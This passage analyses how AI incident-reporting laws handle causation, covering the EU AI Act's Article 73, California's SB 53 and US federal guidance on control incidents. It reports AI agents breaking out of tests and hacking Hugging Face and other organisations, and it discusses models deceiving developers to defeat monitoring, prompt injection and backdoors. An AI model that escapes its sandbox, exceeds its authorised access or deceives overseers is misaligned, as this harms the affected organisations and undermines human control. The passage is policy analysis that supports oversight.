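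The result is encouraging but slightly overstates how well the test works, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. In 2021, somebody first had to notice it from individual cases. Young men are also more prone to myocarditis without any vaccine, so they might have been over-represented even if the vaccine had been harmless. The test finds groups that report a harm more often, but showing that the product caused the harm requires comparing them with people who didn't use the product.

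In their second experiment, the researchers used American mortgage applications from 2019 to find which groups lenders turned down unusually often despite healthy finances. Nobody had filed reports about these decisions, so they simulated the reports. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed between about 400 and 640 reports on average to flag a first group, depending on who was assumed to report. The flagged groups did experience such refusals at 1.65 to 1.7 times the average rate. Raising β to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed to between about 4,600 and 16,400.

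In the simulation, when people with poor finances were the most likely to complain, the tests also signalled a problem sooner but tended to flag groups that had suffered less. In one such run, a faster test flagged groups whose average risk was only 5% above normal.

The method could help with the earlier example of a triage tool that rates everyone over 80 slightly too low. Suppose people over 80 make up 20% of critically ill patients but 40% of those the tool wrongly rates as low risk. If staff and families reported every miss, the over-80s would have twice their expected share of the reports. But families may be less suspicious when a very old relative dies. If staff and families reported only half of the misses involving over-80s but all of the others, every 100 misses would produce 20 reports about over-80s and 60 about other patients. The over-80s' share would fall to 25%, only 1.25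 times the expected share, and a test with β set to 1.5 would not detect the problem.

### Harm without a single event

These methods all depend on people reporting something that happened. Some harms don't happen at an identifiable moment, and the person affected may not recognise them. Someone who slowly loses touch with reality over months of talking to a chatbot is unlikely to file a report, and their conversations may not look alarming individually.

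*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "standing conditions" for continuing harms across a large population that have no clear beginning or end. Laws that define an incident as an event handle these harms badly. If the presence of harm is enough to trigger a report, the duty to report never stops applying and the reports become meaningless, but if it isn't enough, the law misses the harm altogether.

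According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI has said that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Anthropic's researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk of weakening the user's own judgement, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. That rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

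Neither figure measures how much harm the chatbots caused. Some of OpenAI's 500,000 users would have been ill even without ChatGPT, and some may have turned to it because they were ill. The figures also can't be used to compare the companies, because one counted people with certain risk factors and the other counted conversations with a certain potential.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm should trigger a report. Banks already do something similar with fraud, expecting some losses and escalating when they exceed a set tolerance. Before anyone could set such thresholds for AI, companies would have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously instead of publishing occasional studies.

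This kind of trigger doesn't depend on what caused any individual's illness, and random variation matters little when a chatbot has so many users. Suppose 0.07% of a chatbot's 700 million weekly users, or 490,000 people, show signs of a crisis. If the cases are independent, chance moves that number by only about √490,000 = 700 from week to week. A rise to 0.08% would add 70,000 people, far more than chance could explain. The rise could still come from a change in who uses the chatbot or in the software that detects the signs.

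A developer can often separate these explanations by giving a new model to a random half of its users. If signs of crisis become more common only in that half, the new model is almost certainly the reason, though it may have changed how people talk rather than how they feel. This is much better evidence of cause than studies of individual cases are likely to provide, and only the developer can collect it. A reporting rule could therefore require developers to run this comparison and report any difference above a set size.

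A trigger based on change misses harm that was there from the start. If a chatbot has always made some of its users ill, those cases are part of the baseline. The trigger can also miss gradual change. If each new model raised the rate by 2% and the tolerance were 5% above the previous model, twelve releases would raise the rate by 27% (1.02¹² ≈ 1.27) without triggering a report. Comparing every model with a fixed early baseline would catch the gradual rise. Catching the original harm would require a ceiling on the rate itself, which somebody would have to set without knowing how many of the ill users would have been ill anyway.

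## AI definitions that require a link to harm

The best-known official definitions of an AI incident start from a particular case and require the AI system to have led to the harm, whereas a ceiling on the rate of harm would work without anyone knowing what made a particular person ill. The OECD published its definition in 2024, and the EU put a similar one into its AI Act the same year. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues incidents but can't demand reports, requires only a much weaker link between the system and the harm.

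### What each wording requires

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, written to help companies apply the EU's reporting duty, quotes both official definitions. They differ from the database's definition in all four parts of a trigger:

| | OECD: AI incident | EU AI Act: serious incident | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "event, circumstance or series of events" involving the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems | "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system | "event" |
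| Outcome | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of rights | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Harm or near harm |
| Link element | "directly or indirectly leads to" | "directly or indirectly leads to" | "implicated" |
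| Certainty | Not stated | Not stated in the definition | "alleged" |

Both official definitions use "leads to" rather than "may lead to", so an event qualifies only if the system actually led to the harm. The link can be indirect, such as through a nurse or a loan officer, but it must exist.

The OECD's wording includes a broad range of events. It doesn't require a malfunction, and "circumstance" could cover a triage tool that rates everyone over 80 slightly too low. A person applying this definition needs to know that the system led to the harm, but not what, if anything, went wrong inside it.

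The EU's definition leaves out "use" and "circumstance", so on its face it requires establishing both that something went wrong with the system and that this led to the harm.

The OECD has a separate category, the AI hazard, for events that are only potentially harmful, such as near misses. An unexplained death doesn't fit well as either an AI hazard or an AI incident, because the harm has already happened but nobody can yet say that an AI system led to it.

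This matters less for the OECD than for a regulator, because the OECD doesn't fine companies for late reports. It would matter more in a law that copied the OECD's wording.

The AI Incident Database's definition requires almost no causal knowledge. Its editors may have a but-for cause in mind, but they need only an allegation of one. The disadvantage is that a death nobody publicly connects with an AI system will never enter the database, even if the connection would have been clear to an investigator.

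### The clock in Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act creates a duty to report incidents that meet the EU's definition. It applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes tools for triaging emergency patients. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. In the triage case, this is the vendor. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

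Under the draft guidance, a hospital that identifies a serious incident has 24 hours to tell the vendor. If the vendor doesn't answer within 24 hours, the hospital takes on the vendor's duties.

The deadlines vary with the harm, as the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* shows:

| Serious incident | When the report is due | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Immediately after the provider or deployer establishes or suspects a causal relationship | 10 days after awareness |
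| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | Immediately, with no separate mention of cause | 2 days after awareness |
| Anything else | Immediately after the provider establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days after awareness |

Suspicion is enough for a death, so the Act comes closest to the rules on drugs and medical devices where the harm is worst.

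The two-day limit applies less often than it seems to, because operators of water, gas and electricity networks already have to report disruptions under other EU laws. According to the draft guidance, Article 73 therefore covers only violations of fundamental rights by the high-risk systems used in those sectors. One of the other laws gives operators 24 hours to report anything that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so, whatever the cause. The authorities would probably hear about a power cut quickly, but might not hear that an AI system contributed to it.

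Article 73 puts the steps after the trigger in a sensible order. The provider can send an incomplete first report and must then investigate without delay. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance gives software updates and changes to log files as examples of such alterations.

However, this ban covers only the investigation that follows a report. Before reporting the triage death, a vendor might be able to release an update fixing the handling of blank fields, and lose the version that had rated the patient, without violating the ban. A late trigger can therefore lead to lost evidence as well as delay.

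### Aware of what?

The outer time limits seem to solve the circularity described at the start, in which a company must finish an investigation to learn whether it has to report. If a company has 15 days to report "in any event", it shouldn't matter whether anyone has found the cause by then.

But the 15 days start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the "serious incident", which the Act defines as one that leads to harm. On a literal reading, a vendor that knows a patient has died, but not whether its tool contributed, is not yet aware of a serious incident, so its 10 or 15 days have not begun. Taylor Wessing seems to read the article this way, since it says the deadlines start once a provider knows of a potentially serious incident *and* has established a causal link or sees a reasonable likelihood of one. On that reading, the outer limit only restricts how long a company may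 take to report after it has connected its system with the harm.

The article's wording provides a good argument against this. It refers to a causal link "between the AI system and the serious incident". If the definition of a serious incident already includes the system's link to the harm, this phrase is redundant. The phrase makes much better sense if "serious incident" means the harm itself, such as the death. Justice O'Connor noticed the same ambiguity in *Saks*, where "accident" could mean either the event or the injury. If "serious incident" means the harm, the period begins when the company learns of the death, and "in any event" has its ordinary meaning.

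The second reading also goes too far if taken literally, because a vendor would have to report every death it heard about among the patients its tool had rated. A workable middle position is that a company is aware of a serious incident once it knows of a harm on the Act's list and of facts that connect its system with that harm, such as a low rating shortly before the death. The outer limit would then remove most of the circularity.

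The draft guidance gives this position some support. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is irreversible, and the Commission writes that a provider who still can't tell whether it is after two days should send an initial report. A company that has to report while unsure about the outcome arguably also has to report while unsure about the cause. But the Commission doesn't state this in the draft, and on the general deadlines it only repeats the Act's words about awareness.

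### The Commission's but-for test

The draft guidance explains "directly or indirectly leads to" with a but-for test. Under this test, an incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened without it. The incident also counts as a cause if, without it, the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred".

The words "without it" in the Commission's test refer to the *incident*, not the AI system, which helps with a problem in the triage case. The incident there is the wrong rating, so the natural comparison is with a correct one. On the invented figures used earlier, the patient would have had only about a 38% chance of living with no tool, but about a 60% chance if the tool had correctly given a high rating, so the death is more likely than not to count.

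The phrase "in its concrete form" also seems to make the test easier to satisfy. If a patient would have died within weeks anyway, and a wrong rating brought the death forward to that night, the death in its concrete form would not have occurred without the rating.

The parenthesis is harder to interpret. "Reasonably likely" and "more probable" are different standards, and "respectively" does not settle which applies. Suppose medical reviewers had put the chance that prompt treatment would save the patient at 50% instead of 70%. The chance of survival after a correct rating would be

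0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43.

A company that applied the draft guidance's "more probable" test would conclude that the rating had not caused the death and would not report it. But Article 73 requires a report even if the company only suspects that its system caused a death, and a 43% chance is surely enough for suspicion. The Act overrides the guidance, though a company that preferred not to report could cite the official draft.

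The draft's examples of indirect causes are less strict than its test. In one, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable and a lender then refuses them a loan. In another, which is close to the triage case, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor therefore misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. These examples show that a human decision between the system and the harm doesn't break the link. But "easy to identify" is a strict requirement, and blood clots in the lungs don't always meet it.

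The Commission is less clear about what an incident is. It describes one as a deviation in performance that nobody planned or programmed. The triage tool's treatment of blanks was programmed, so the vendor could deny that there was an incident under this definition. Yet the draft also lists "misclassifications" as examples, and a low rating for a patient with a dangerous clot is a misclassification even if the code ran as intended. The list is the better guide, because a company can often recognise a wrong output long before it finds the cause.

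The but-for test also fails when two systems make mistakes and either mistake alone would have caused the harm. Suppose the triage tool rates the patient as low risk, and another company's blood-test tool wrongly clears them too. If either mistake was enough to delay treatment, the delay would have happened without the other, so neither is a but-for cause and neither company would have to report. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* makes a related criticism, that the draft assumes a simple one-to-one relation between a system and a harm, while some of the most serious risks come from AI systems interacting. The OECD's phrase "one or more AI systems" handles this better because it allows someone to consider both mistakes together.

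### The exclusion for user error

The draft then excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users", but still includes those that involve reasonably foreseeable misuse.

As with the misuse exclusion considered at the start, the vendor could blame the blank oxygen field and say it has nothing to report, and nobody could properly test that claim until the engineers' findings around day 200. The hospital has the better argument, since staff in busy emergency departments can be expected to skip fields, but the vendor decides first whether to report.

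A footnote in the draft quotes a better rule from the EU's law on medical devices, whose definition of an incident *includes* "use-error due to ergonomic features". One example would probably be a screen that lets a nurse move on without entering a critical reading. The Commission could have followed this model by requiring companies to report suspected user errors and label them as such.

### An unfinished text and a moving start date

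The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced the draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. Parts of the draft were unfinished. In the passage on medical devices, for instance, the words "For example" are followed only by an ellipsis. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026.

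It is also unclear when companies have to comply with Article 73. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, then postponed much of the regime for high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for one postponed duty, which requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights.

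That duty and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are both in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. If the Omnibus postponed only the chapter on high-risk systems, Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers few systems until the classification rules take effect. Either way, the vendor of a triage tool can probably treat December 2027 as the earliest practical date.

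### The triage death on day 1 and day 15

Suppose Article 73 does apply and the triage tool is not a medical device. By day 15, the hospital has learned about the blood clot and the empty oxygen field.

| Definition | Day 1 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Nobody can say whether the tool led to the death | Arguable, but nobody knows whether a higher rating would have saved the patient |
| EU AI Act, with Article 73 | Reportable if the hospital or the vendor suspects a link | Reportable, unless the exclusion for user error applies |
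| AI Incident Database | Qualifies as soon as someone publicly blames the tool | The same, with better evidence |

Under the EU rule, whether the death is reportable on day 1 depends on whether anybody suspects a link to the AI system. A death soon after a low rating seems a good reason for suspicion, but a hospital could honestly say that it had none, because some patients with correct low ratings die of something else. The US device rule is firmer here because it applies when there are reasonable grounds to think that a device may have contributed, whatever the hospital's staff thought. The EU's Article 73 applies to a death "as soon as" the company suspects a link, which may reward a company that is slow to suspect one.

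The two readings of "aware" also produce deadlines two weeks apart, which is too much uncertainty for a ten-day reporting period. If the ten days start when the hospital learns of the death and the low rating, they end on day 11, and a vendor that first hears about the case on day 15 is already four days late. If they start with the first evidence of a causal link, which comes with the post-mortem, they end on day 25.

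The answer changes again if the tool is a medical device, as software that guides a patient's care often is. Article 73 then covers only infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The report would go through the device rules instead, even if the tool had clearly killed the patient. This avoids duplicate reports, but the part of the AI Act's definition that still applies is the hardest to apply early, because someone must first conclude that the law was breached. The draft guidance narrows this part further, to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. The tool that rates everyone over 80 too low might qualify as age discrimination, but someone would first have to compare its ratings across many patients.

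### General-purpose models

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, have a separate duty under Article 55. They must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal quotes it. The article sets no deadline in days and no standard for how certain a company must be about the cause.

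The definition doesn't fit these companies well either. The draft guidance on Article 73 leaves them out, noting that the Act defines a serious incident only in relation to AI *systems*. A model, such as GPT-5.6, is a component of a system, such as a chatbot. For models, the Commission relies mainly on its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act.

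The Code sets deadlines similar to those in Article 73 and adds one of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved in the incident. A company can know this without knowing what harm the model caused, so this is a better starting point than awareness of a "serious incident".

The Code also covers near misses, which the Act doesn't mention, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Companies don't have to report near misses, but a company that has signed the Code must reassess its safety framework if they suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. A near miss can thus lead to an internal review that nobody outside the company hears about.

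### The Hugging Face incident

A case in July 2026 tested these rules. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had carried out the attack during an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that the agents were built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI also notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

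Cause was the easy part to establish, since OpenAI's disclosure left no real doubt that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Even on 16 July, when the public did not yet know whose agent it was, an AI system was clearly "implicated" as the AI Incident Database uses the term.

The outcome is much harder to fit into the EU's definition. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing models is not obviously critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property is the most natural category, but under the draft guidance on high-risk systems, such harm is serious if it prevents the owner from using the property for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. That test is easier to apply to a burnt-out car than to a compromised server. The infringement category might apply if the agents had obtained personal data. Without the Code's separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches,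 a company could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report.

There is also a dispute about whether the Act covered the test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The difference may depend on whether an incident involves a model already on the EU market. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models as unreleased. If the other was already on that market, OpenAI had duties as its provider. If a later incident involves only an unreleased model, it will be harder to say which duty applies.

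Other lawyers think that the Act did not apply even in July. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry said that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. According to the legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to companies that have put a model on the market.

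Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they never release to the public may still fall under the Act. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

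The comparison is persuasive as policy, since an intrusion does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But as a trigger for reporting, it makes the duty depend on where an escaped model goes. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company with no connection to Europe, the failure in the test would have been the same, but the AI Office would have had no clear right to be told about it. A company would also have to trace the effects of an escape before it knew whether it had to report.

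Scannell's argument about the text is stronger, but the Commission makes the better case for what a reporting law should do. Amending the law to cover incidents during development would resolve this better than relying on a contested interpretation.

### What OpenAI did not report

OpenAI did not report every incident of this kind. In September 2026, independent security researchers disclosed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had not submitted an incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

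Whether this case counts as an incident can depend on how much certainty a definition requires. The researchers' allegation of a near harm is enough under the AI Incident Database's definition. Under the EU's definition, a company that cannot confirm the allegation can say, perhaps correctly, that it isn't aware of a serious incident.

Euractiv also says that OpenAI did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum, but Hennis had written ten days earlier that the company had reported it. Both consider it hard to say whether the law required a report. Hennis notes that nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running, and Euractiv says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Euractiv infers from the cases that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty narrowly.

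### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked companies whose models have systemic risk extra questions about Article 55.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office found that the documents they had voluntarily handed over were insufficient. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the Commission's questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

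These are requests for information, and the Commission has not announced that either company broke the Act. It can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, so even a prompt report would not guarantee an outside inquiry into the cause.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked where in the EU the incidents had effects, what the companies had changed since, and how many incidents there had been. The Commission would not have needed to ask for the number if companies had been reporting every incident.

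## AI definitions that look at what the system did

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody seriously disputed what the agents had done, but lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's definition covered the result. A rule that defines an incident by what the system did can avoid that dispute. Under such a rule, if an agent opens files that its operator has put off limits, the event is reportable even if it hurts nobody, so nobody has to trace a harm back to the agent.

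This approach would have missed the triage death, because the tool produced a rating, as it was designed to, and crossed no limit. But suppose an AI agent managing the same hospital's waiting list moved patients down the list without a nurse's required approval. Under a conduct rule, the hospital could report that on the same day, even if every patient recovered. Conduct rules suit systems that act by themselves, so a law that also covers systems that only advise needs an outcome rule as well.

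A conduct rule still raises questions of cause, but they are about why the system behaved as it did rather than what caused the harm. A developer may have to work out whether a model deceived it or made a mistake, or whether someone outside the company told an agent to misbehave.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident". The statute's text, in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

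| Kind | What has to happen | What has to follow | Does it need an injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Harm | No, because very large property damage is enough |
| Loss of control | A model is out of control | Death or bodily injury | Yes |
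| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Nothing, but the conduct must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | No |

Only the deception limb defines an incident by what the system did. The other three require harm and connect it to the event with words ("results in", "resulting from" and "causing") that are as causal as any in the EU's definition.

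**Compromised weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. SB 53 fairly clearly makes their theft reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury, though summaries of the law disagree on this. The words "that results in death or bodily injury" follow a list of three acts involving the weights (access, modification and exfiltration), and the natural reading applies the condition to all three. A foreign government could therefore copy a frontier model, and the developer would not have to report it to California under this provision until someone was injured or killed. Even then, the developer would need to know that the attacker had used the stolen copy and not some other model. This fits badly with the statute's findings, which call for prompt reports of "ongoing and emerging risks".

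A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. "Materially contribute" is looser than "cause" because other people's acts can also contribute to the harm. But if an unsupervised model's cyberattack killed ten people, the developer could argue that the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 had not materialised.

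**Loss of control.** A minor injury to one person is enough to meet the injury threshold. But if nobody is injured, a model can escape from a test and break into other companies' computers without meeting this part of the definition. The statute also doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could dispute whether it lost control of a model that it was able to switch off an hour later.

**Deception.** This part of the definition applies before anyone is hurt, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, but it requires a judgement about what the model was doing. Suppose an agent tells its developer that it ran a safety check when it did not. The agent may have been hiding something, or it may have lost track of its own work, as language models sometimes do. Only the first is a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring, and the developer may need to read the agent's logs and repeat the task many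 times to tell which happened. A rule could avoid this judgement by covering any false account an agent gives of its own actions that stops a control from working. That rule would also cover many honest errors, and somebody would have to separate them from the deception afterwards.

The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer has to predict whether this behaviour makes a future disaster more likely, instead of tracing a past harm back to the model. That is not much easier, and the developer making the prediction is also the one that would have to report.

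The statute excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Testers in such evaluations provoke deception on purpose, and the state would learn little from a report each time they succeeded. Unlike the EU draft's exclusion for user error, this one depends on what the test was designed to do, which the developer usually knows from the start. Deception that turns up unexpectedly in a test of coding skill would still count.

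A model that deceives anyone other than its developer falls outside the limb altogether.

### Discovery and the deadlines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. "Discovering" is ambiguous in the same way as "aware" in the EU's Article 73. If the definition of an incident includes the resulting injury, a developer that knows its model weights were stolen but doesn't know about the injury has not yet discovered a reportable incident.

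The 24-hour deadline has a less obvious gap. It applies when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already be a critical safety incident. Stolen weights or a loss of control meet that definition only once someone has been hurt. An escaped model that is about to injure its first victim therefore doesn't qualify unless it also comes under the deception limb. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, and a sensible developer would call the authorities anyway, but the text doesn't clearly require it to.

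The report form has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. The report doesn't have to identify a root cause, though under three of the four limbs the reasons the incident qualifies will include a causal link. Members of the public can also report incidents, which helps when the developer is slow to see a connection.

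New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow at the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, both use essentially California's definition but give developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues explain that an earlier version of the RAISE Act had tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final version is broader but has the same gaps as California's law. A shorter deadline doesn't help with events that the definition leaves out, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

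A different definition could replace California's without a new statute. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document, and violates state law if it fails to meet those standards. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on companies that opt in, so its exact wording matters.

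### What counts as a control incident

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA comes much closer to defining an incident purely by conduct. A control incident requires the agent to take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight. It doesn't require an injury, and it "may or may not affect an external party".

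Those limits can be "explicit or implicit". Including implicit limits partly solves the problem that an operator with vague rules has fewer breaches to report. An agent that impersonates a witness can breach an implicit limit even if nobody wrote a rule against it. But people can disagree about which limits were implicit, and a company deciding whether to report will be tempted to recognize very few.

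People can also disagree about what counts as "significant". The guidance recommends that companies set up severity scores for incidents, but lists its own work on such scores as a future task.

A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If an agent tries to send money without authorisation and a filter blocks the payment, that is probably a near miss. Because the definition refers back to control incidents, the word "uninstructed" applies here too, and the company would have to ask whether somebody had told the agent to take the action that nearly succeeded.

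The guidance classifies an event as a control incident when the AI system is the source of the trouble, and as a cybersecurity incident when a system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, however, may cause only a control incident.

In its press release, the NSA (2026) described the same guidance differently, saying that control incidents involve "significant actions with real-world impacts" that are outside "the user's intent". Requiring real-world impact would exclude an agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a laboratory, although the guidance plainly includes such a case. Requiring actions to be outside the user's intent would exclude an agent that ignored its operator's limits because a user asked it to, even though this compromises the operator's controls. A company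 that read only the press release could easily under-report, so the guidance's definition is the better one to copy.

Neither text settles who reports when one company builds a model and another tests it. Fischer and Presta mention a test, run by an outside lab, in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. The lab was arguably the operator whose limits Gemini broke, but SB 53 puts the duty to report on the model's developer.

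### Who told the agent to do it

The guidance calls an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it. Its footnote on prompt injections also treats the actions of an "intentionally backdoored model" as instructed. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model, usually to be triggered by a particular phrase or situation.

A company can check fairly quickly what it told its own agent, but ruling out an adversarial source will often take much longer. An agent doing a long task may read thousands of web pages, emails and files, any of which might contain planted text. A backdoor may leave no trace in the logs of the run where it took effect, because whoever planted it did so during training. The answer can also depend on a stranger's intentions, because the source has to be adversarial. If an agent obeys a line on a web page, the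 action is instructed if an attacker wrote the line to trick agents, but uninstructed if someone wrote it innocently for human readers.

Even after finding planted text, the company has to decide whether the agent acted because of it. Software makes this easier to test than most causal questions, because the company can run the task again with and without the text. Suppose it does so 100 times each way:

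| | Forbidden action with the text | Forbidden action without it | Share of actions due to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 | (60 − 5) / 60 ≈ 92% |
| Agent B | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | (60 − 40) / 60 ≈ 33% |

The last column assumes that the planted text never makes an agent behave better. Agent A almost certainly acted because of the text. Agent B would probably have broken its limits anyway, and an agent that does so in 40% of runs without any prompting is a serious problem.

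The definition and its footnote seem to give different results for Agent B. Planted text directed the agent to take the action, so under the main definition the action was instructed and the event doesn't count. But the footnote covers actions "resulting from" an injection, and Agent B's action probably didn't result from it. The footnote also concludes only that instructed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves open whether they could be a lesser cause. To apply the footnote, companies would need to rank causes, which the US Supreme Court avoided in *Saks* by requiring only that one link in the causal chain be unusual.

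### A wording that leaves the reason open

A neutral definition would cover any significant action by an agent that goes beyond the limits its operator set, whatever led the agent to take it. The reporting form could ask whether an outside source directed the action, with "unknown" as a possible answer. A company could report the action on the day it found it and correct the answer later.

There are good reasons for the guidance's distinction. Hoefer argues that a jailbreak and an agent that crosses a boundary by itself are very different events, even if the headlines look alike. They also need different fixes. Better filtering of what the agent reads may stop an injection, but it won't help much with an agent that ignores its limits unprompted. If statistics mixed the two, a regulator could hardly tell whether agents were becoming harder to control.

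These are reasons to record who directed the action, but not to require anyone to know that before reporting. A drafter who wants to keep the exclusion could get most of the same benefit from a default under which the company treats an action as uninstructed until it has evidence that an adversary directed it.

The exclusion probably does little damage for now, because the guidance is voluntary and, according to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force is looking at a broader range of incidents, including hacks and jailbreaks. The exclusion would do more damage in a law with fines, because so many web pages contain instructions to click, submit or download that a company that wanted more time could nearly always find a possible prompt injection to investigate.

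### Three cases from the summer of 2026

Hoefer observes that reporting delays can be measured between several dates. The most useful are when the event happened, when the developer detected it, and when the developer told the relevant authorities.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Apparently not public | By 9 October |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October |
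| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

None of the three led to a known injury, and none of the public accounts describes a model deceiving its own developer. On those facts, SB 53 would not have required anyone to report them.

Anthropic's model turned to the State Department's live website after its practice copy of the visa application form failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the division between May and August and adds that the department had not processed any of the applications when the problem was discovered. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that it had notified each agency involved in the cases it described and briefed the White House.

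Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, and that seems right. The model was supposed to do the task inside the practice copy but went outside it. A company could establish that just from where the form was sent, without first ruling out a prompt injection, which would take longer.

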